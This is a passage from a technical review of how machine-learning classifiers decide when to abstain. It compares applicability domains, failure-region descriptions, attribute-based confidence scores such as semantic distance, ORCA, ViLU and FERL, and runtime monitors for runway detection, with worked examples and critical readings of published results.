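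| MBTR | 14.2 | 44% | 7.6 | 12.8% | 1.7% |
| SOAP | 14.1 | 78% | 11.7 | 13.3% | 9.0% |
| n-gram | 14.7 | 52% | 10.2 | 16.2% | 10.8% |
| Atomic | 65.5 | 85% | 60.2 | – | – |

The first three models have almost the same average error. But MBTR is much more reliable than the others on crystals where the unit cell has at least 50 atoms, the angle between its two longest edges is at most 98.83°, and the average distance between neighbouring aluminium and oxygen atoms is at most 2.06 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). SOAP's region depends only on the shape of the cell. The cell's longest edge must be at most 3.87 times its shortest, and two of its angles must be close to 90° or on the correct side of it.

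The condition on cell edges found for SOAP may have come from the model's cutoff radius. SOAP used only information within 10 ångströms of each atom, which could distort how it represented long, thin cells. When the researchers increased the radius to 30 ångströms, longer than any edge in the dataset, the search no longer produced this condition. A readable region can thus help developers repair a model as well as restrict its use.

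Part of the reduction in error comes from crystals that are easier to predict because their energies vary less. Sutton and colleagues checked this with a measure that compares the errors with the spread of the true values, where 1 is perfect. The measure barely changed for SOAP, from .84 to .85, but rose from .83 to .88 for MBTR, so MBTR does seem better suited to its region.

Impact also doesn't measure whether the remaining error is acceptable. Sutton and colleagues used relative errors in their search, but if we calculate impact from the absolute errors in the table, the atomic model has the highest value, 4.5 compared with 2.9 for MBTR. Yet the atomic model's average error inside the region is still eight times MBTR's. A designer with a risk limit should therefore look for the largest region within that limit rather than the region with the highest impact.

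Chemists can also choose which materials to screen, so they can look for new ones only inside the region. Users of a traffic-sign classifier can't choose which signs it encounters, so low coverage is more of a problem there.

### Domains based on the density of the training data

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, criticise Sutton and colleagues' method for producing a single connected region when a model may work well in several separate ones. Their alternative needs no named attributes. They assume that a model is reliable where it had plenty of training data.

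A program places a small bump around each training example in feature space and adds the bumps up, which gives a density at every point. The dissimilarity of a new input x is

d = 1 − density(x) / highest density at any training example

Here d is 0 where the training data are densest and 1 where no training example is nearby. The model's prediction counts as in-domain if d is below a cutoff, which the researchers choose using labelled data. The domain can have any shape and any number of parts.

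To test this, they needed a definition of a reliable prediction. They called a single prediction reliable if its error was smaller than the typical error from always predicting the average value. This is a lenient standard, since a useful model should do much better. They also sorted the predictions into groups with similar d and applied a similar standard to each group's overall error. Precision is the share of accepted cases that were reliable, and recall is the share of reliable cases that the cutoff accepted. For random forests, the results on three datasets were:

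| Dataset | Reliable predictions | Precision and recall, single predictions | Precision and recall, groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of atoms | 57% | .96, .89 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength of steel | 64% | .64, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Superconductors | 62% | .62, 1.00 | 1.00, .61 |

On the last two datasets, the cutoff that best balanced precision and recall for single predictions accepted everything, so the model would never abstain. A designer could instead demand higher precision and accept lower recall. The results for groups are much better because averaging smooths out the random variation in individual errors. Density therefore seems to be a good guide to where a model's average error is high, but often a poor guide to which predictions are wrong.

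Density also depends only on the training inputs, so two models trained on the same features get the same density map even if one fails where the other succeeds. Like Müller and colleagues' competence regions, the domain has no readable description.

### From attributes to sentences

In computer vision, researchers have mostly searched for regions where models fail. Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014), in *Towards Transparent Systems*, proposed giving each system a "specification sheet" that lists the ways it fails. They grouped misclassified images by semantic attributes, using a form of logistic regression that gives most attributes a weight of zero, which keeps the descriptions short. A sheet for a face recogniser might list blurred images, faces turned to the side, or young white women with heavy make-up.

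The sheets predicted failures in recognising faces and animal species better than several baselines, and people without technical training could follow them easily. To measure how useful the sheets were, Bansal and colleagues plotted accuracy against how often a person or program following the sheet used the system, effectively an accuracy-coverage curve. *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) instead predicted the likely accuracy on a given input.

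Bansal and colleagues' method requires a fixed set of attributes. Models such as CLIP, which place images and text in the same feature space, let researchers use whole sentences instead. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, do this in five steps:

1. Split the images into "hard" and "easy" ones by the model's confidence, or by its errors if labels are available.
2. Group similar images within each set, typically into 15 clusters.
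3. Compare each cluster's centre with a long list of sentences, such as "an image taken at night".
4. For each hard cluster, find the nearest easy cluster and prefer sentences that fit the hard one better.
5. Keep three sentences per hard cluster and combine them into one list.

The comparison in step 4 is meant to remove sentences that are true but irrelevant. If both clusters show highways, "a highway scene" can't explain why one of them is hard.

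To check a sentence, Csurka and colleagues measured the model's performance on all the images it describes. The sentence counts as a failure description if this performance is below the model's average by at least a fifth of a standard deviation. They tested a network that labels every part of a street scene. It had learned from images taken in clear daylight, and they applied it to three more varied datasets. These sentences met the standard on some datasets but not on others:

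| An image ... | WD2 | IDD | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| taken at night | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| of a tunnel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| taken in foggy weather | Yes | Yes | No |
| taken in rainy weather | Yes | Yes | No |
| taken in snowy weather | Yes | No | No |

On ACDC, all three versions of the method that compare hard and easy clusters selected fog, and two of them selected rain, although both conditions narrowly missed the standard. They probably missed it because ACDC contains so much bad weather and darkness that the network does not perform much worse in fog than it does on average across the dataset. Missing the standard therefore doesn't mean that the network is safe in fog.

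The same three versions missed "taken at night" on ACDC because the nearest easy clusters also contained night images. They found it when the images were split by actual errors instead of confidence. Splitting by confidence needs no labels, but it can put confident errors among the easy images, where the method doesn't look for failures.

No version performed best on every dataset. Of the 36 example sentences that Csurka and colleagues list, the version with the strictest filter selected 13 for ACDC, and only 5 of those met the standard. The result also depends on the candidates. A list written by a language model included near-duplicates such as "mesmerizing moonlight" and "enigmatic night".

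### An agent that proposes and tests attributes

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent that uses the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than a list of candidates, to propose attributes that may affect a vision model's score. SAIA then generates or edits images to test each proposal, for example by changing the colour of a suit.

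When the agent reaches a conclusion, a program generates new images with and without the attribute and compares the vision model's scores. If the two sets of scores are too similar, the agent studies the exceptions and starts again. In one run, the agent first concluded that a detector relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears. But the highest scores came from images of a child holding or playing with the bear, so the agent revised its explanation.

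The researchers built 130 test models with known dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores away from beaches. SAIA's explanations predicted the models' scores better than explanations from three earlier approaches did, and SAIA's explanations improved over successive rounds. When a model required two attributes at once, SAIA found both in four of five cases. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only one of five, perhaps because it stopped after finding the first. A similar agent that didn't test its conclusions never found both.

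SAIA also reported that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. This suggests that YOLOv8 may miss people who cross elsewhere, but the experiment measured scores on generated images, not errors on real streets. YOLOv8 can give a pedestrian a lower score and still report them if the score is high enough. To use "no crosswalk" as a warning with a known error rate, someone would have to count how many pedestrians YOLOv8 misses in real photographs without crosswalks.

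### Regions that tell people when to rely on a model

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee et al., 2023) looks for regions where people decide badly whether to use a model's answer, either by ignoring a model that is better than they are or by following one that is worse.

Each region is a neighbourhood in feature space, with a centre, a radius and a weight for each dimension. A language model writes a description from 15 examples inside the region and 5 outside. The program then looks for counterexamples, which are images outside the region that fit the description well and images inside that fit it badly. It prompts the language model with these to get a better description. For a group of empty highways at night, the first description didn't mention that the roads were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were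 some. After two corrections, the description specified an uncongested highway.

The method was less successful at recovering regions that the researchers had planted in the data. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the planted and discovered regions was .02 for road scenes, .07 for everyday photographs and .17 for exam questions. A region can improve decisions without matching a planted one, but these results are a reason not to treat its description as the true cause of the errors.

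In the user study, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images or answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. About 50 people took part in each condition of the traffic-light task. Some had lessons on the regions beforehand, with examples and descriptions. Some saw advice on whether to use the model's answer whenever an input fell in a region. The table gives the share of correct decisions:

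| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with model | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With lessons and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With advice only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points (p = .042 after correction for multiple comparisons) but made no difference on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that participants already knew when to rely on the model for the exam questions, because it was much better than they were and its written explanations often revealed its uncertainty.

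It is less clear that the descriptions caused the improvement. Simpler lessons, which used regions from another method and gave no descriptions, led to an accuracy of 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference from the full lessons is small given standard errors of about 1.3 points on each figure.

### Regions that fit by chance

A search through thousands of descriptions will find some impressive regions even if the attributes have nothing to do with the errors. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of all inputs, at random, and the designer has 800 labelled examples with 20 yes-or-no attributes. There are 9,120 ways to combine three conditions on different attributes. If each combination describes 100 examples, the chance that any one of them contains no errors is .95^100, or 0.6%. On average, about 54 of the 9,120 regions will contain no errors.

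If only one region is tested, 100 examples without an error give an upper bound of 3% on its error rate, at 95% confidence. But a designer who searches many regions could report dozens with that bound even though the true error rate in every one is 5%. Likewise, in a search for failures, some of the regions that look worst do so only by chance.

One remedy is to correct the bound for the number of regions, as in the search for a threshold. Dividing the 5% chance of failure by 9,120 raises the bound from 3% to 11%, which is valid but not very useful. The other remedy is to choose one region and count its errors on fresh examples. If the region's earlier result was luck, a new sample of 100 will contain five errors on average, and the chance of finding none is again 0.6%. If the region does have few errors, 100 fresh examples are enough for a bound of 3%, because the designer is testing only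 one region. An uncertainty wrapper uses a separate calibration set for the same reason.

Sutton and colleagues' regions passed this kind of test. For MBTR, the average error in the region was 7.6 both on the crystals used in the search and on those held back. For the n-gram model, the figures were 10.3 and 10.2. The search also found the same regions in four to five of the six splits. The coverage factor in the objective favours large regions, which helps because luck has less effect on an average over many examples. However, the test was not completely independent, because each crystal held back in one split was used in the search in the other five and so could influence which region the researchers finally kept.

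Data are no longer fresh once the designer has used them to make a choice. If a region fails and she tries others on the same examples, the test set becomes part of the search. She then needs to correct for the number of regions she tries or collect new data.

### Why a description of errors is not a rule for abstaining

Finding a failure region, even one confirmed on fresh data, doesn't establish that a system can safely answer everywhere else. Suppose a search on the traffic-sign photographs reports rainy nights, where the error rate is 12%, and the designer has the system abstain there. The error rate on the remaining photographs is 1.8%, which is under a 2% limit overall, but they include dry nights, where the classifier is wrong 5% of the time. The search wasn't required to find every region with a high error rate, so the designer would still have to measure the error rate on what is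 left, as for any reliability domain.

Some descriptions also can't be applied before deciding whether to rely on the model. Mozannar and colleagues told participants, among other things, that the model's accuracy was 62% on images with one to four traffic lights, 90% on those with more than five, and 86% on those with none. A system that could sort images this way beforehand would not need the model, because it would already know whether each image contained a traffic light.

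A region's description can also cover different inputs from the region itself. Mozannar and colleagues' program gives advice when an input lies within the region's radius in feature space, whereas a person who remembers the description "uncongested highway at night" judges whether those words fit the input. As with predicted attributes, the designer should count errors on the inputs selected by whichever method will be used in practice.

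Finally, abstaining in a region helps only if whoever takes over does better there than the model. Mozannar and colleagues therefore compare the model with people, which requires records of human decisions as well as the model's errors.

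## Checking a prediction against the attributes of its class

A reliability domain shows how often a classifier is wrong on a kind of input, such as photographs taken on rainy nights. A designer can also use attributes to check a single prediction. If a classifier predicts a stop sign but the sign in the photograph looks round and blue, the prediction is suspect even if the photograph was taken in dry daylight, when the classifier is usually right.

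This check uses attributes of the object that differ between classes, such as shape and colour, rather than the conditions in which the picture was taken, such as rain and darkness. The designer needs a list of the attributes each class should have and a program that identifies them in the input.

### Semantic distance

Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications*, turned this check into a confidence score called *semantic distance*:

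1. Write down the attributes of each class as a vector of ones and zeros, called the prototype.
2. For a new input, predict an attribute vector s.
3. Look up the prototype p of the class that the classifier predicted.
4. Compute d = 1 − (s · p) / (‖s‖ ‖p‖).
5. Abstain if d is above a limit.

The fraction in step 4 is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose that a traffic-sign system uses four attributes, and that the classifier labels photograph A "speed limit 60" and photograph B "no overtaking":

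| | Round | Red | Crossed out | Number | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype of "speed limit 60" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Attributes of photograph A | .9 | .8 | .1 | .9 | .004 |
| Prototype of "no overtaking" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Attributes of photograph B | .9 | .8 | .7 | .1 | .139 |

With a limit of .1, the system accepts the prediction for A and abstains on B. An operator can see that B failed mainly because the sign looks crossed out. B actually shows the end of a no-overtaking zone, a sign that is round and crossed out but not red. Its distance from the prototype for that class is .190, so the attributes don't fit the correct class well either.

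Brunner and colleagues found this confusion in their own classifier. It predicted that some signs ending a no-overtaking zone were both red and crossed out, a combination that no sign in their list had. The camera lens had caused red fringes in the photographs, and these fringes were mostly absent from the training images. Developers could fix this by adding such fringes to the training data.

A simpler version of the check takes the most likely value of each attribute and abstains if the combination matches no class. But if the classifier predicts "speed limit 60" and the attributes match "speed limit 80", this version accepts the prediction because the combination belongs to a valid class. Semantic distance can catch this error because it compares the attributes with the prototype of the predicted class.

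### The first experiments

A year earlier, *Selective Zero-Shot Classification with Augmented Attributes* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2018) studied a similar score for zero-shot classifiers, which recognise classes without training images of them. Such a classifier predicts an image's attributes and picks the class whose description is most similar. That similarity is the obvious confidence score, but it often ranked errors poorly. For several existing methods, the error rate sometimes rose as coverage fell, especially on bird species and on a mixed set of objects.

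Song and colleagues blamed incomplete lists of attributes, since some distinguishing properties are hard to put into words. They had a program learn extra, unnamed attributes, and raised the confidence score when the named and unnamed attributes pointed to the same familiar classes. This improved the ranking on all three datasets. On the mixed objects, the best version used only the agreement between the two sets of attributes and ignored similarity to the class description, so a person could no longer tell from the named attributes why the program abstained.

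Brunner and colleagues tested semantic distance on 12,630 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Their list had 49 attribute values in five groups: shape, colour, crossed out or not, pictogram and number. Monte Carlo dropout had the highest AUROC, using 100 runs of the network. Semantic distance was close behind with one run. Distance to the nearest training examples did slightly worse, but it was tested without the retraining that its inventors recommend. Softmax response ranked most errors well but gave some errors the maximum score of 1.

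The classifier was 99.27% accurate, so it made only about 92 errors, too few to distinguish methods with similar results. Someone also has to write the attribute list. Brunner and colleagues chose traffic signs partly because they thought sensible attributes would be hard to find for the classes in CIFAR.

### ORCA: counting the concepts that fit best

Language models have since made such lists easy to produce. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, asked GPT-3.5 for the visual features of each CIFAR-10 class and selected the ten most distinctive by hand. For datasets with many classes, they took candidates from an existing collection and kept those that best matched images of the class, a step that requires labelled images.

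The ORCA method uses CLIP to score how well an image fits every concept of every class. Each class has K concepts, and ORCA takes the K highest-scoring concepts across all classes. If the image clearly belongs to one class, most of these should be that class's concepts. ORCA predicts the class with the most concepts among the top K, and its confidence is the fraction of the top K that belong to that class.

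A second version gives more weight to higher places. The concept in place i gets a weight proportional to ln(K + 2 − i), and the weights add up to 1. Suppose that K is 4 and a photograph of a ship beside a road produces this ranking:

| Place | Concept | Class | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | four wheels | car | .34 |
| 2 | cargo area | truck | .29 |
| 3 | road vehicle | car | .23 |
| 4 | trailer | truck | .14 |

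With simple counting, car and truck tie at .50. With weights, the system predicts "car" with .57 confidence. Both versions get the class wrong, but a threshold can reject the prediction because its confidence is low, and the concepts suggest that the road misled the model. Nguyen and colleagues show a similar photograph from CIFAR-10, for which softmax response was high.

They compared ORCA with two versions of softmax response. One uses CLIP's usual comparison between the image and the class names. The other averages the scores of each class's concepts. The table gives the AUROC, followed by the share of errors that the system still accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions. EuroSAT and RESISC45 contain aerial and satellite images:

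| Dataset | Class names | Averaged concepts | ORCA, counting | ORCA, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | .889, 59% | .893, 59% | .873, 51% | .890, 53% |
| CIFAR-100 | .812, 71% | .825, 67% | .834, 67% | .834, 67% |
| ImageNet | .794, 73% | .808, 71% | .808, 69% | .809, 72% |
| EuroSAT | .764, 80% | .739, 78% | .762, 78% | .776, 71% |
| RESISC45 | .779, 80% | .775, 82% | .777, 86% | .782, 77% |

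ORCA improves AUROC only slightly over softmax response. Its reductions in accepted errors are larger on some datasets, but neither version is consistently better. The counting version can produce at most K different confidence values, so many predictions tie and the designer has few thresholds to choose from.

The four methods also make different predictions, which affects the final error rate. On ImageNet, accuracy without abstention was 58.4% with class names, 63.2% with averaged concepts and 63.0% with ORCA's counting version. At the thresholds in the table, which give each about 86% coverage, selective risk works out at 35.4%, 30.4% and 29.9% respectively. Nearly all of the improvement comes from using concepts to classify the images rather than from ORCA's ranking. A system that gets three answers in ten wrong is still far from safe, although newer models than this small version of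 CLIP would start from a higher accuracy.

### ViLU: learning to predict failure

A designer can train a second network to judge whether an image fits the predicted class, instead of comparing the image with a list of attributes. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) gives this network three inputs: CLIP's features for the image, its features for the predicted class name, and a mixture of its features for all class names, weighted by their relevance to the image. The network learns from labelled examples to output the probability that CLIP's prediction is wrong.

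On ImageNet, a network that received only the image had an AUROC of .787, below the .808 of softmax response. Adding the predicted class name raised it to .888, and adding the mixture raised it to .895. The same image can be easy to recognise as a ship but hard to recognise as a container ship, so it helps to give the network the predicted class as well as the image.

The size of the benefit depends on the training data. The table gives the share of errors accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions:

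| Dataset | Softmax response | ViLU, trained on the same dataset | ViLU, trained on web images with captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52% | 8% | 54% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 69% | 18% | 49% |
| EuroSAT | 88% | 4% | 86% |
| Stanford Cars | 73% | 47% | 84% |
| Average of 12 datasets | 70% | 29% | 69% |

Lafon and colleagues write that the version trained on web images beats softmax response on all 12 datasets, but their figures show it doing worse on four. The large gains require labelled images from the task itself. On ImageNet, 2.5% of the training data was enough to beat softmax response, though that is still about 32,000 images.

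The comparison with softmax response is also uneven, because softmax response needs no labels. On EuroSAT, CLIP classifies only 36% of images correctly, and a failure predictor that received only the image had an AUROC of .959. A designer with the labelled images needed to train that predictor could use them to train a better classifier.

ViLU does not provide a readable explanation. It might report a 90% chance that "container ship" is wrong, but no part of its output corresponds to containers, masts or the shape of the hull. An operator has to examine the image to find the problem.

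### FERL: rules that abstain and name the odd attribute

*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) keeps the attributes readable by classifying from them directly. A neural network first estimates the probability that each named attribute is present in an image. The paper's method, FERL, then classifies the image from these probabilities with a fuzzy decision tree, which can split an input between branches.

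Each leaf stores the class proportions of the training examples that reached it. If an input reaches a leaf with strength .8 and 90% of the examples there were zebras, the leaf gives zebra a support of .8 × .9 = .72. The missing .2 counts as ignorance. FERL combines the leaves into one support value for each class and one value for ignorance, which add up to 1. It then lists every class whose support is at least the highest support minus the ignorance:

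| Support for A, B and C | Ignorance | Output |
|---|---|---|
| .80, .08, .02 | .10 | A |
| .42, .35, .03 | .20 | A or B |
| .30, .22, .08 | .40 | A, B or C, so it abstains |

FERL identifies unusual attributes in two ways. If the tree tests an attribute whose value lies far outside its range in the training data, the input reaches the leaves with less strength, and FERL can trace the reduction to that attribute. For each attribute that the tree did not test on the way to a leaf, FERL stores the mean and spread among the training examples in that leaf. Suppose the animals in a leaf have a mean "stripes" score of .9 with a standard deviation of .1. A new animal that scores .3 is six standard deviations away, so "stripes" adds 36 to the squared distance and would probably head the list of anomalies.

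On 30 tabular datasets, the largest version of FERL was right 83.2% of the time and had an AURC of .092. Accuracy and AURC were 79.8% and .199 for a conventional decision tree, 81.1% and .106 for logistic regression, and 86.6% and .063 for a random forest, which is much harder to read. FERL gave a single class for 74% of inputs, and its list of classes included the right one for 92%.

On images, FERL was 65% accurate on 200 bird species and 95% accurate on 50 kinds of animal, compared with 71% and 96% for logistic regression on the same attributes. Correcting the attribute probabilities on validation data raised FERL's accuracy on the birds from 59% to 65%, so its rules depend heavily on accurate attribute probabilities. The image experiments don't measure selective risk, so it's unclear how well FERL would abstain when it would otherwise misclassify a known species.

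They do measure how well it rejects unknown ones. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez left out a fifth of the classes at a time from all training, then set a threshold meant to accept 95% of images from known classes. Each cell gives the AUROC for separating known from unknown classes, then the share of images from unknown classes that the system rejected:

| Score | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| FERL | .682, 10% | .862, 57% |
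| Mahalanobis distance | .702, 14% | .880, 56% |
| Distance to nearest training examples | .705, 14% | .882, 53% |

FERL performs nearly as well as the specialised detectors and also identifies attributes, but it still accepts nine in ten birds of unknown species. A new species usually has familiar colours and a familiar beak in a slightly different combination, so none of its attributes looks very unusual. The experiments also don't check whether a bird expert would point to the same attributes as FERL.

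To test shifted data, the researchers added random noise to seven of the table datasets and used lists calibrated to contain the right class 90% of the time. With noise of one standard deviation, accuracy fell to 50%. Lists based on ordinary class probabilities still had about one class each and contained the right one only 55% of the time. FERL's lists grew from 1.4 to 4.1 classes, which is a useful warning of the shift, but they contained the right class only 77% of the time, still well short of 90%.

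### Choosing the limit

These methods all score how well the attributes fit the class, and the system abstains when the score crosses a threshold. FERL's lists use a threshold that changes with the ignorance of each input, while its anomaly score uses a fixed one. The scores are readable but don't give an error rate, so a designer still has to choose the threshold on a calibration set, as with softmax response.

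### When the attributes mislead

Three more photographs show how semantic distance can fail with the same four traffic-sign attributes:

| Sign in the photograph | Prediction | Round, red, crossed out, number | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 80 | Speed limit 60 (wrong) | .9, .8, .1, .9 | .004 |
| No overtaking, with faded paint | No overtaking (right) | .9, .2, .1, .1 | .166 |
| End of no overtaking | No overtaking (wrong) | .9, .8, .1, .1 | .009 |

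With a limit of .1, the system gives both wrong answers and withholds the right one.

The check misses confusion between the two speed limits because their classes share all four attributes. Brunner and colleagues' longer list includes the number on the sign, which separates them only slightly. If the system reads all five attribute groups perfectly, an 80 sign labelled as 60 has a distance of .2, because one group in five disagrees, but so does a correct prediction with one misread attribute. A blue arrow sign labelled as 60 would have a distance of .6, so a threshold between .2 and .6 would catch that error but miss the speed limit confusion. Reading the number is also the hard part of telling the two speed limit signs apart, so this attribute is likely to be least reliable where the classifier needs checking.

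The faded sign is an atypical member of its class. A prototype describes how the sign should look, so a large distance can mean either that the prediction is wrong or that the sign is unusual. Raising the limit to accept the faded sign would also accept photograph B, whose distance is .139. The designer could store a second prototype for faded signs, but that prototype might match other classes better.

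In the last row, the attribute predictor makes the same mistake as the classifier, so the wrong prediction looks consistent. Brunner and colleagues' method can fail this way because it computes the attributes from the classifier's last hidden layer. Its training labels also come from the class, so every photograph of a red sign is labelled red, even if the paint has faded. The predictor can therefore learn to recognise the class and output its attributes.

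Vision-language models have a similar tendency. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) found that models trained to match images with text, such as CLIP, tie objects to their usual attributes so closely that the word "yellow" can partly stand in for "lemon". A high score for an attribute may therefore reflect the object the model recognised, as it may with prompts that contain the class name.

*CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) measured the effect with pairs of images that differ in the number of some feature, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears. People counted correctly 98.9% of the time on normal images and 97.5% on altered ones. The average accuracy of 16 vision-language models fell from 91.6% to 49.5%, and most of the wrong answers were the usual number for that subject. A model that mistakes one animal for another would probably also report the usual features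 of the wrong animal, although the experiment didn't test this.

An attribute predictor can have high overall accuracy and still repeat many of the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 images wrong, and the attribute predictor repeats 30 of those mistakes. These 30 images are 3% of the total, so the predictor could be right on 97% of all images and still miss 60% of the errors it was meant to catch. A designer should therefore test the predictor on images that the classifier gets wrong. Reading the attributes with a separately trained network or another sensor may reduce the number of shared mistakes.

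## How the two approaches compare and combine

An attribute of the input can be easy to detect and closely related to a classifier's error rate, yet add no information beyond the confidence score. For example, if the classifier's confidence falls in rain as much as its accuracy does, a confidence threshold already rejects the doubtful photographs without a rain sensor.

### What a description can add

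The ideal confidence score is η_h(x), the probability that the classifier's prediction on x is correct. A description that a program computes from x can't improve on this score's ranking of inputs, because the description contains no information that x lacks.

In practice, nobody knows η_h, and softmax response can miss signs of a likely error because it depends only on the logits, as *A Canary in the Neural Mine* points out. A separate sensor can also supply information that isn't in the image. For example, two chest X-rays may look identical although only one of the patients has a fever, and a thermometer reading then makes one diagnosis more doubtful than the other.

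Let s be the confidence score and a the description. The description can improve the ranking exactly when, for at least some inputs,

P(correct | s, a) ≠ P(correct | s)

In words, accuracy must still depend on the attributes among inputs with equal confidence. A designer can check this on a calibration set. Suppose that a network gives 2,000 photographs a confidence of either .9 or .7:

| Confidence | Weather | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
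|---|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | Dry | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| .9 | Rain | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| .7 | Dry | 800 | 640 | 80% |
| .7 | Rain | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The confidence scores match the average accuracy, since 90% of the predictions at .9 are correct and 70% of those at .7. But at either level, a prediction is much less likely to be correct in rain. A confidence threshold alone cannot meet a 5% risk limit, because even the predictions at .9 are wrong 10% of the time. Answering for every photograph taken in dry weather also exceeds the limit, with an error rate of 12.5%. A system that requires both dry weather and a confidence of .9 meets the limit and answers for 40% of the photographs.

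A classifier can have a higher error rate in rain even if knowing about the rain adds nothing to its confidence score. Suppose it is right on 90% of the photographs it scores .9 and 70% of those it scores .7, whatever the weather. Once a photograph's score is known, knowing about the rain doesn't change the probability of an error. But if 80% of dry photographs and only 20% of rainy ones score .9, and the rest score .7, the error rate is 14% in dry weather and 26% in rain.

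Real scores take many values, so the designer has to compare photographs within narrow bands of confidence. If a band is too wide, the rainy photographs may simply have scores near its lower end. A regression that predicts errors from both the score and the attribute avoids this problem if its form fits the data.

### SceneRejector

Few experiments compare the two approaches directly. None of the 18 methods in Pugnana and colleagues' benchmark abstains by semantic description. The closest comparison is a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology. Chen (2022), in *Towards a Safer and More Reliable Selective Classifier*, built SceneRejector to catch cases where a network recognises a room from the wrong objects:

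1. Crowd workers rate how relevant each object is to each type of room. Chen combined these ratings with a measure of how specific an object is to one type, which removes walls and keeps stoves.
2. For each new photograph, a saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect the network's prediction.
3. An object detector names the objects in the highlighted areas.
4. A decision tree accepts or rejects the prediction according to which of the relevant objects are among them. The tree learns from photographs that the network classified correctly or incorrectly.

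Chen tested this on two networks whose training data other researchers had biased to cause confident errors. For one network, those researchers had removed people from the training images of every room type except kindergarten classrooms, so the network learned to associate people with classrooms.

Chen compared the rules by scoring a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k, with k varied from 0 to 10. Under this scoring, Chow's rule is to answer when the probability of being correct is above k/(k + 1). Chen tested this threshold, a threshold tuned on 300 other photographs, SceneRejector alone, and SceneRejector combined with each threshold.

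In the eight cases the thesis presents as representative, the tuned threshold alone did best in five and the tuned threshold with SceneRejector in three. Adding a threshold generally improved SceneRejector, but the combination usually did no better than the threshold alone. So in most cases, the highlighted objects added little useful information about errors beyond the confidence score.

SceneRejector did reject many errors with a confidence above .8. In two examples, the network labelled a kitchen as a dining room with a confidence of .79 and .83, and the saliency maps highlighted chairs and tables. Chen explains the rejections by noting that these objects aren't typical of kitchens. But they are typical of dining rooms, the class that the network predicted, and in use nobody would yet know that the photographs showed kitchens. ("Table" is also on Chen's own list of kitchen objects.)

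The experiment was a weak test of the idea. Chen turned the task into a separate yes-or-no question for each type of room, which removed most of the effect of the biased training. For instance, if a network mistakes a kitchen for a classroom, it is still correct that the room is not a bedroom. Each network was also tested on only about 100 photographs.

Chen concludes that SceneRejector is most useful when the classifier is badly calibrated. Across 13 of the yes-or-no classifiers, the correlation between calibration error and SceneRejector's advantage over the tuned threshold was .41. If the two were unrelated, a sample of 13 would show a correlation at least this strong about one time in six.

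Heng and Soh also describe dependence on calibration as a weakness of scores based on logits, and a threshold of k/(k + 1) depends on calibration. But a threshold tuned on labelled examples needs only a good ranking, and *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* (2024) notes that recalibration often leaves the ranking unchanged. SceneRejector should therefore have an advantage over a tuned threshold where the score ranks errors badly, whether or not the score is well calibrated.

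### Three monitors for landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three kinds of monitor on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- The *operating-conditions monitor* reads the aircraft's position and orientation from its sensors. It rejects an image if they are outside the operational design domain, for example if the aircraft is rolled by more than 10 degrees.
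- The *image-properties monitor* measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of these is extreme by the standards of the training images.
- The *internal monitor* looks at the values in the network's last layer. It rejects a detection if they are outside the ranges typical of correct detections.

The experiment compares descriptions with the internal monitor, which uses another signal from inside the model rather than a threshold on softmax confidence. The network had already discarded detections with a confidence below .695.

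The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, located it too inaccurately, or reported one that wasn't there. Dario and colleagues give the share of all images that were errors caught, errors missed and correct results lost. Coverage and selective risk follow from these figures:

| Monitor | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate among rejected images |
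|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.2% | – |
| Operating conditions | 80% | 19.6% | 22% |
| Image properties | 81% | 19.9% | 21% |
| Internal | 89% | 18.1% | 38% |
| Operating conditions and internal | 72% | 17.6% | 27% |
| All three | 59% | 17.7% | 24% |

Using all three monitors reduced coverage by 41 points and selective risk by only 2.5. The first two did hardly better than a random choice of images, which would have an error rate of 20%. Only the internal monitor clearly selected errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone. But monitors that rejected images at random would show much the same pattern if they rejected mostly different images.

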